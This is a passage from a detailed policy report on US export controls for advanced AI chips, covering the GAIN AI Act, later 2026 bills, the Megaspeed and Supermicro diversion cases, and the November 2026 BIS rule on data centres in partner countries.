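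Early press coverage made the amendment sound broader than this. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that American buyers would go ahead of Europeans and that Nvidia would be unable to sell the H100 abroad at all. Under the text in the Congressional Record, a German buyer would have needed no licence, and American buyers would have had no claim to its chips. The supposed export ban came from a non-binding opening statement of the "sense of Congress", which called on officials to deny licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. That statement named no destination, so an official who took it literally would have denied Malaysia H100s.

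The sponsors rewrote the bill that autumn. Moolenaar's new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), came out on 31 October with a Democratic co-sponsor, Raja Krishnamoorthi. Banks, Warren and four other senators followed on 6 November with the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Both versions dropped the general licence requirement for partner countries and redefined countries of concern as about two dozen embargoed or similarly restricted countries, including China. They covered a buyer in a partner country only if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a country of concern.

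| | September 2025 amendments | House bill, October 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exports that need a licence | All except those to groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 | Those to buyers in, or controlled from, a country of concern | Same as the House bill |
| Sales in which Americans come first | Those to embargoed countries and hosts of their military or intelligence facilities | Every sale that needs a licence under the bill | Same as the House bill |
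| Chips not meant for data centres | Covered if powerful enough | Exempt | Exempt |
| Public notice of a planned sale | Includes price and quantity | BIS decides the contents | BIS decides, but sellers need not reveal prices or customers |
| Trusted US companies in partner countries | No exemption | Exempt from existing licence requirements | Exempt from existing licence requirements |

All the versions covered chips much weaker than the H100. A chip was covered if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Any chip that could move at least 1,400 gigabytes a second to and from memory was also covered, regardless of its TPP or density. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the first threshold, but it would have been covered because of its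 fast memory.

### One export application

Suppose that Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur that belonged to a Chinese cloud company. Under the Senate bill of November 2025, the sale would have gone as follows:

1. Nvidia checks the buyer and the chip. Because the ultimate parent is Chinese, the bill applies even though the chips are going to Malaysia.
2. Nvidia publishes a notice and gives Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
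3. A startup in Texas asks for 2,000. Nvidia must give it preference if it takes real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. If several American buyers want the same chips, BIS may not choose between them.
4. Nvidia checks its order book. It must certify that it has no backlog of American orders for the H20 or for a comparable chip made in much the same way.
5. Nvidia looks ahead 12 months. It must certify that it can't reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American buyers.
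6. Nvidia certifies that it isn't offering foreign customers better prices or terms for the chip than it offers Americans.
7. Nvidia applies for a licence to export the remaining 8,000. BIS must refuse if the certification is missing. If Nvidia supplies it, BIS reviews the application as usual and may still refuse.

The right of first refusal in steps 2 and 3 would have delayed Nvidia's sale by three to six weeks and perhaps diverted some of the chips to American buyers. The backlog test could have stopped the sale altogether. The bill defined a backlog as a documented American order that the seller had not filled, or would be unable to fill, within standard delivery times. If Nvidia had been late delivering 500 H200s to a university in Ohio, it could not have certified the export of 8,000 chips unless BIS accepted that the H20 and H200 were not comparable.

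The bill's effect would have depended largely on what counted as a standard delivery time. If every customer waits a year for chips, a year may become the standard, and an order that has waited ten months would not count as part of a backlog. The bill would have given BIS 90 days to write guidance on the definition.

A Malaysian-owned company could have ordered the same 10,000 chips without any of these steps, though it would have needed a licence under the September text.

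### The exemption for trusted US companies

The autumn versions also made some exports to partner countries easier. A company BIS had designated a "trusted United States person" could send chips to any country that was not a country of concern without a licence, even where existing rules required one, as long as it kept ownership and control of the chips once they were running. In November 2025 this would have mattered most in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Microsoft could have equipped its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without applying for a licence, while the Emirati company G42 would still have had to apply.

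To become trusted, a company had to protect its chips against theft and diversion and undergo an audit or sign an attestation every year. It had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. The Senate version added a preference for chips from factories that support American semiconductor manufacturing.

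The GAIN AI Act had the same 50 percent limit as the Diffusion Rule but none of the rule's further limits on middle-group countries. Under the act, a hyperscaler with a million H100s could have put 500,000 of them in the UAE, compared with 70,000 under the Diffusion Rule. Neither version of the bill set conditions on who could rent the chips remotely.

The Senate version's certification requirement did not apply to chips designed and made exclusively for a company's internal use. This exemption could also have helped hyperscalers that design their own AI chips, such as Amazon and Google, but BIS would have had to decide whether renting those chips to cloud customers counted as internal use.

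### Why the chipmakers and cloud companies split

Nvidia and AMD opposed the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported it and that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Anthropic also supported the bill.

Chipmakers had little to gain. The backlog test threatened their sales to Chinese companies, including those with data centres in partner countries. The trusted-company exemption would have steered new Gulf data centres towards the hyperscalers, on which Nvidia already depended heavily.

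The hyperscalers would have received chips before Chinese buyers and could have built in more countries without waiting for licences. The second benefit probably mattered more to Microsoft and Amazon, because both had recently told investors that chips were not their main bottleneck. It also matched Microsoft's earlier request for strict security standards without country limits, and Microsoft could easily have met the 50 percent condition because it already expected to keep most of its computing power in the United States.

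The exemption appeared in the text two weeks before the *Journal* reported the two companies' support. It may have won them over, but the timing doesn't show that they asked for it.

Anthropic would have gained less directly. It rents much of its computing power from cloud companies, so it would have benefited if they received chips sooner, and it competes with the Chinese developers that would have waited longer.

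### The arguments over putting Americans first

The sponsors presented the bill as a matter of fairness to American customers. Moolenaar said it would guarantee that "no American company is ever put behind a foreign adversary buyer", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, also made a security argument. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, noted that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a chip for China that was more powerful than the H100.

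Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* that giving American buyers priority was protectionism. The bill covered chips such as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Howell is right that buyer priority is an odd way to protect national security, because a chip that is too dangerous for a Chinese company to have is still too dangerous when no American buyer wants it. The bill makes more sense as a way to ration chips that officials have already decided China may buy.

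Howell also argued that the bill would revive key features of the Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia told Tom's Hardware "should not be revived". This objection was fair for the September text, which would have required licences for much of the world, but much weaker for the November version, which required them only for buyers linked to countries of concern. Howell compared the right of first refusal to the Diffusion Rule, but that rule did not include one. The closest remaining similarity was the 50 percent condition for trusted companies.

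Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) focused on how the bill would work, arguing that buyers would offer less for chips that an American could take at the last minute, and that foreign chipmakers could use the public notices to undercut American sellers. The Senate bill partly addressed the second objection by letting sellers omit prices, contract terms and customers' names from the notice. The effect on prices would also have been small in a shortage, because a seller with more orders than chips doesn't need to discount.

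Brookings was more persuasive on the certifications. A chipmaker depends on outside factories, so an American order may be late for reasons that have nothing to do with a sale to China. After a shortage, officials may also think the company should have foreseen it. The Senate bill limited this risk by judging the forecast on material information the company had at the time, including what it had told investors. But a company that misjudged "standard" delivery times could still have been accused of misrepresentation, for which the bill required BIS to set penalties. Brookings disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, but both companies supported the bill, so their donations are unlikely to explain Brookings's opposition.

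### Whether American buyers were short of chips

The September texts said that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans were waiting many months or longer. Warren also described long waits. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Tom's Hardware that supply was so tight that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use.

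Nvidia denied this, saying that its worldwide sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and that H20 sales did not reduce its supply of other products. Howell quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who had said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

The largest buyers' statements support Nvidia's position. In late October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, told investors that the bottleneck was perhaps power, though it might move to chips at some point. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said her company had not really been short of processors in the past few years but had lacked space or power. Both companies supported the Senate bill, which came about a week after these statements.

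But a hyperscaler's experience is weak evidence of what a startup or a university faces. Companies that order hundreds of thousands of chips can reserve supply well ahead, and smaller buyers may wait behind them. The sponsors named small businesses, startups and universities as the bill's beneficiaries but published no figures on how long these buyers waited. If the hyperscalers' orders caused those waits, moving Chinese buyers to the back of the queue would not necessarily have helped, because the bill did not give smaller American buyers priority over larger ones.

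The supply claim became more convincing in 2026, when Nvidia itself reported supply constraints. But by then Nvidia was selling so few H200s to China that sending them all to American customers would hardly have shortened their wait.

Nvidia's claim about the H20 was plausible for chips already in a warehouse, since nobody could turn them into a different product. It was weaker for new production, which needs factory capacity and memory that could go into other chips. The bill tried to address this overlap by counting American orders for comparable chips made in much the same way.

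Neither side's argument was fully consistent. If American buyers had no trouble getting chips, Nvidia could have signed the certifications easily, and the bill would mainly have added paperwork and delay. On the supporters' side, a chip sold in France is just as unavailable to a startup in Ohio as one sold in China, so a bill mainly about shortages would have put American buyers ahead of partner countries too. The sponsors instead narrowed the bill, which suggests that they cared more about keeping chips from China than about shortening the wait for American buyers.

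### From the Senate vote to the January 2026 rule

On 9 October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its version of the defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act in a package of amendments that leaders considered uncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senators voted on the whole defence bill, so the 77 who backed it did not necessarily all support putting American chip buyers first.

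The House had passed its own defence bill in September without a similar provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the Senate's provision. The White House opposed it, and Nvidia lobbied to have it removed. The final text of December 2025 left it out. The standalone bills did not become law either.

Part of the idea survived in a January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China but required the seller to show that the sale would not take production capacity from American customers. Banks said the rule incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

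The BIS rule gives some evidence about the critics' predictions. Nvidia obtained licences and shipped some H200s to China under it, so a US-supply test does not necessarily end exports. The evidence is limited, because Chinese restrictions held down orders and BIS could decide how strictly to apply the test. BIS can also repeal the rule, whereas a test written into law would also bind the next administration.

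The rule did not include the exemption for trusted American companies in partner countries. Those companies had to wait until July 2026, when BIS exempted them in the UAE without requiring them to keep half of their computing power in the United States.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks's next bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology Act*, or AI OVERWATCH Act (U.S. Senate, 2026), reached the Senate in April 2026. It would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. In practice, the ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell generation and its equivalents, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200.

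Less advanced chips could still go to China under individual licences. Before approving one, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the export would not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, violate existing controls on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. Congress would have 30 days to block the licence.

In this version of the supply test, OVERWATCH would make Commerce vouch for the sale, and members of Congress could question its judgement before the chips were shipped. The GAIN AI Act would have put that burden on the seller, so Nvidia would have had to vouch for its own order book and risked penalties for a false statement.

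The bill would affect partner countries mainly through its language on remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick backed. Limiting remote access would affect operators in countries such as Malaysia that rent computing power to Chinese customers. A statute would also be harder to reverse than BIS's November 2026 rule on the subject.

The 18-month ban would have little immediate effect on Nvidia, because US policy already keeps Blackwell chips out of China. Faisal reported that the company earned $2.4 billion in the latest quarter from selling less advanced chips there, about 2 percent of its revenue. The ban would hurt Nvidia more by removing its chance to persuade the president to allow sales of better chips to China.

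### Tracking chips in partner countries

The Chip Security Act would affect many more buyers in partner countries. According to Faisal, it would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, to catch diversion. Warren, who supports the bill, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". On that description, tracking would apply in Germany and Japan as well as Malaysia, although BIS does not require licences for most buyers in any of the three.

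One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × response time in milliseconds

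Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. If smugglers have moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply will take at least 26 milliseconds, and the smugglers can only add to that delay.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the network may be busy. A chip that never replies may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or inside a secure network with no outside connection. Officials would still need people to investigate. The method also works only if nobody extracts the secret key from the chip.

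Inventory monitoring is less demanding. Software or regular reports would show the seller which chips an operator still has. The seller could learn that 500 chips were missing, but not where they went.

Neither method would detect remote use, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents stays where it should be and passes every check.

Tracking would burden most honest buyers less than the Diffusion Rule. A company in Poland could buy any number of chips without waiting for permission. Governments that want their own computing power might object more strongly, because they may not want hardware that sends data to an American company or agency. Huawei could use that concern to sell its own chips, though buyers worried about foreign access would have reason to worry about Chinese equipment too.

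Nvidia has already accepted some monitoring. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States, meaning smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia can decide which customers its own requirement covers and change it later, so the company can accept it more easily than a rule written by the Commerce Department. The announced version would apply to foreign neoclouds, whereas Warren wants to cover every buyer of exported chips.

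### Pressure on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by companies in partner countries, such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It would also restrict the servicing of machines already there. Partner governments would have 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. The implied threat is that Washington would otherwise apply its rules on foreign-made products directly to their companies.

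Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, after negotiators softened an earlier version of the bill that would have banned it outright. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so controlling their servicing gives Washington leverage over machines that Chinese factories installed years ago. It doesn't have that leverage over AI chips already running abroad. ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

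Restricting what allies may sell to China can help some American companies, whereas restricting which AI chips allies may buy usually reduces American companies' sales. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials already face US controls on sales to China, so they would benefit if their Dutch and Japanese competitors faced the same ones. Nvidia might benefit too, because Chinese factories would then make fewer Ascend chips for Huawei to sell in partner countries.

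The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to choose between giving up their companies' sales and risking a dispute with Washington. Beijing has also objected, with a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington saying that arbitrary disruption of supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Where the three bills stand

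News reports on 14 July 2026 said that the three bills would go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, and Banks announced the inclusion of AI OVERWATCH the next day. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October. By then, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's.

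Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). They had reason to think this might work, because the GAIN AI Act had been dropped at the same stage a year earlier.

On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned over his affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. He answered questions from two House committees on 1 December and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The affair and his testimony renewed efforts to restrict chip sales, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026).

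Shortly before the Senate hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, agreed to let the three bills into the final defence package. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee handles export controls, and Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills.

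The timing suggests that the affair helped the bills, probably by making them harder to remove from the Senate's package. But the affair can't explain why the bills existed or how they got into the package four months before Huang resigned. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, the problem the Chip Security Act is meant to address. Banks also reminded him that Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Neither that exchange nor Nvidia's new tracking requirement shows that the company supports all three bills.

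Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 percent. He expected a bargain in which President Trump would get Huang back at Nvidia and Congress would gain more control over chip exports. Darrell West of Brookings thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending and money for the war with Iran.

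As of 5 December 2026, none of the three bills was law. Negotiators were expected to release the final defence package within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it. The White House could still press for changes before the release, as it did in 2025, but it would now have to persuade leaders who have already agreed to the provisions.

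## Enforcement against data centres in partner countries

The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement is still only a proposal, but the US government can already act when chips in a partner country reach a restricted user. BIS can inspect data centres, blacklist companies and require licences, and the Justice Department can prosecute. By December 2026 they had done all of this over chips that passed through Southeast Asia. The main investigation began in 2024, but BIS did not blacklist the company at its centre or introduce a new licence rule until November 2026, within two weeks of Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia.

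### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, took its present name in March 2023 as it expanded into AI computing, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). Its former chief executive, Alice Huang, is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

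The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments gave this chronology in a joint statement, which appeared in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

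Singapore's police and customs service had been running their own investigation since February 2025. They learned of the American interest only on 24 June, the day of the US inspection, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Several companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

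Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so breaking the US chip rules is not in itself an offence there. Lying about a server purchase can be an offence, which prosecutors charge as fraud by false representation and which carries up to 20 years in prison. But to prove that a declaration was false, the police have to show where the servers ended up, and the records are in other countries.

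In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from re-entering the country. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Megaspeed says that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business".

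Singapore has gone further in other cases. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies, some of them with fraud over server purchases. On 13 November it charged a fifth person, the director of a local company, with 41 offences involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight AI chips, a common number, the total was about 7,300 chips.

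The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after criticism from members of Congress and administration officials, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Sellers in any country now need a licence to supply the company with goods covered by US export rules. The listing came 17 months after the inspection. Nvidia's own ban had been in place for most of that time, but it could not bind other suppliers.

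### The Supermicro-linked indictments

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro. On 8 December they unsealed a new indictment that added a fourth, Shuwei Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao owns and runs a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors describe as affiliated with Megaspeed and the Chinese military.

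Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers containing Nvidia chips for Megaspeed and its customers, and coordinated their shipment to China. He allegedly used his own companies as a front to hide who wanted the servers. The indictment values the diverted Supermicro servers at more than $2.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). At $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that would pay for about 50,000 chips. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have let a middle-group country import about that many H100s in three years.

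| Person or company | Role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder of Supermicro | Charged; pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Former Supermicro sales manager | Charged; a fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Former Supermicro contractor | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei Shao | Head of a Chinese electronics company | Charged; a fugitive |
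| Supermicro | Maker of the servers | Not charged |
| Megaspeed | Alleged buyer | Not charged; on the US blacklist |

Liaw, Chang and Shao face charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. So far only Sun has pleaded guilty in the case, and that plea doesn't establish anyone else's guilt. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. A blacklisting doesn't prove it either, because BIS can blacklist a company on reasonable suspicion, without a trial.

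Supermicro blamed "three rogue individuals" for bypassing its compliance process, and said it had refused to do business with Megaspeed since February 2025. A week before prosecutors unsealed the new indictment, Jensen Huang told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Nvidia has since told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly filing will be late because it is examining possible export-control violations and reviewing its disclosures. It says it is cooperating with the government.

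If the allegations are true, the scheme would have been illegal, because every version of the chip rules since 2022 has required a licence to ship the servers to China. For much of 2025 and 2026, the law was far less clear on whether a Chinese company could buy chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia or rent them there from someone else.

### The licensing gap for Chinese subsidiaries

The 2023 licence requirement covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in partner countries. The Diffusion Rule later changed the paragraph containing that requirement to apply worldwide, and the new wording stayed in the regulations after BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025.

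If the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company had ordered 5,000 H100s that September, an exporter could have concluded that the sale needed no licence, because the only licence requirement then in the text was the worldwide one and BIS had suspended it. The exporter could also have concluded that suspending the new paragraph restored the old one, which still required a licence because the buyer's parent was Chinese. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) described a "lack of clarity" since May 2025 about whether parts of the Diffusion Rule that had repeated earlier BIS guidance still applied.

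In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS said that its 2023 licence requirement still applied to sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, settling a question it had created more than a year earlier. Nvidia maintained that the requirement had bound it all along. If so, the guidance changed nothing for its direct sales, but much of its hardware reaches data centres through server makers and resellers, which had to interpret the rules themselves.

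It is hard to tell how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime. Sellers who believed they needed no licence would not have applied for one, so BIS's licensing records can't show the number. The gap may also make past sales hard to punish. A criminal conviction for breaking export controls requires a wilful violation, and a company that had relied on BIS's public announcement of May 2025 would have a plausible defence.

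Renting was simpler because it was legal. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer barred from buying H100s could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The data centre's owner broke no US rule by serving it, as long as the sale of the chips to the data centre had been lawful.

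### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that dealt with both routes. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, though Morrison Foerster noted that people in the industry had expected some of its provisions. BIS used its power to issue the rule without proposing it first. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

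The rule restored the 2023 licence requirements to the text of the regulations and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. It also repealed the separate control on the weights of advanced AI models.

The most visible change for partner countries is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, Johnson reported. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company can't buy chips under its own licence and freely resell them to another company in Malaysia. The UAE, whose main buyers have needed no licence since July, is not on the list.

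A sale needs no licence if the final recipient or user meets the rule's terms and either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must still report the transaction to BIS, which gives the agency a record of deliveries to US companies' data centres in Malaysia.

The other control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In practice this mostly means Chinese companies. The rule defines significant as more than 12 million TPP in total:

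12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is about 220 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or three racks of 72. That is generous for a Chinese retailer with a regional website but very tight for a Chinese AI developer, since a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on 758 H100s. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, so a Chinese company could still serve a fair number of overseas users from a data centre below the threshold.

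BIS anticipated some obvious ways around the numerical limit. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a large Chinese customer between two linked buildings, which share resources and balance work as one system. If an operator buys chips for a Malaysian bank and wants to switch them to a Chinese tenant a year later, it needs a separate licence for the change of use. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a little American content doesn't apply either. But separate data centres count separately, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to keep computing power for Chinese customers apart from the rest.

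Enforcement depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't protect itself by not asking. The rule directs exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership. Those checks will identify a subsidiary that carries its parent's name but are less likely to expose a front company like the one prosecutors describe in the Shao case.

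Data centres that were already over the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence for their existing Chinese customers. Those that keep serving these customers without one "face future export restrictions". The threat should work on an operator that wants to expand and replace its hardware every few years, but one that expects to lose its American supply anyway has less reason to give up a paying customer.

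The legal status of chips that data centres rented to Chinese companies before the rule remains in dispute. Morrison Foerster called several of BIS's assertions about those rentals "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have grounds to object to any penalty for what it did before November.

### Two data centres in Malaysia

The rule affects US and non-US companies very differently, even when they build in the same place. Suppose a US hyperscaler and a Malaysian cloud company each want 5,000 GB300s for new data centres in Johor, Malaysia.

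The hyperscaler's supplier checks that the order meets the terms of the exemption, ships the chips and reports the transaction. The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. Both companies can then rent chips to Malaysian banks and hospitals, although the Malaysian company must also follow any conditions in its licence.

If a Chinese AI developer then asks each operator for 500 GB300s, or about 27 million TPP, the American company also needs a licence, because the US-company exemption applies only to the five-country requirement and not to the data-centre control. If the developer wanted only 100 GB300s, about 5.4 million TPP, neither operator would reach the threshold, but both would exceed it with three such customers at one site.

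| Step | US hyperscaler | Malaysian company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Import 5,000 GB300s | No licence; the supplier reports the transaction | Licence |
| Rent them to Malaysian customers | No further licence | Allowed, subject to the licence's conditions |
| Rent 100 to a Chinese developer | Below the threshold | Below the threshold, but the licence may forbid it |
| Rent 500 to a Chinese developer | Licence | Licence |
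| Keep a Chinese customer that had 500 before the rule | Licence by 17 February 2027 | Licence by 17 February 2027 |

The two companies face the same federal limit on large Chinese customers, but only the American one can tell its other customers when their computing power will be ready. A Malaysian bank choosing between them in early 2027 might prefer the hyperscaler for that reason alone. The Malaysian company could rent capacity from the hyperscaler and resell it, or look for chips that US rules don't cover. It might also become a contractor, because the exemption covers American end users as well as American recipients. A local firm that equipped a building for Microsoft might avoid the licence it would need to equip its own.

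There is a reasonable case for treating American and foreign operators differently. US courts can reach an American company's executives and assets directly, and a hyperscaler with a worldwide business has much to lose if caught breaking the rules. But American nationality is only a rough proxy for good controls. One of the defendants in the Supermicro case is a US citizen who co-founded an American company. A Malaysian operator with a clean record and a short list of local customers might well be a safer recipient than an American newcomer that qualifies because its parent company is based in the US.

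The November rule, which concerns who uses AI capacity, is also narrower than the limits on American companies that Washington had considered before. Under the Diffusion Rule, the hyperscaler could have put no more than 7 percent of its computing power in Malaysia, a limit meant to control how much of the world's AI capacity sat in one middle-group country.

### The halt in Nvidia's shipments

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, going further than the rule required. Dell, Supermicro and others told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Brazil, the fifth country covered by the rule, was not among those named.

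The rule requires most buyers in these countries to wait for a licence but exempts American ones. If Nvidia is also holding back servers for American-owned data centres, it has for now imposed a stricter limit than the government did. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). A short pause while lawyers review a 132-page rule would be normal. Nvidia also had unusual reasons to be cautious, because its former customer Megaspeed had just been blacklisted and Nvidia's own records were under review.

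Nvidia loses little by stopping all sales to the four countries, because its chips are scarce. Stopping them hurts buyers there, including those with no Chinese customers. A data-centre developer in Johor may already be paying for land, power and loans, and it can't appeal against a supplier's decision as it could against a refused licence.

Singapore's government agreed to continue discussions with Washington about Megaspeed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, who was visiting Canberra when Commerce blacklisted the company, said Singapore would continue its own investigation. The Home Affairs ministry had already said it expects companies in Singapore to take other countries' export controls into account, though it doesn't enforce them. This position lets Singapore prosecute dishonest buyers without accepting that American law applies on its territory.

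Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises the industry, expected "major implications for a broad set of industries" from the parts of the rule that nobody had anticipated. It encouraged companies to comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Both determine how many Chinese customers a data centre can keep, so anyone who wants to loosen the rule without opposing it openly has an obvious reason to seek changes to them.

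### Penalties on American and allied companies

The usual punishment for a company that breaks export controls is a fine. In July 2025, the Justice Department announced that Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, would plead guilty and pay about $141 million in criminal and civil penalties over sales to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials and Bosch reached settlements in 2026.

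| Company | Home country | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials | United States | About $126 million | $252 million | 2 |
| Cadence | United States | About $45 million | $141 million, including criminal penalties | 3 |
| Bosch | Germany | About $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 |

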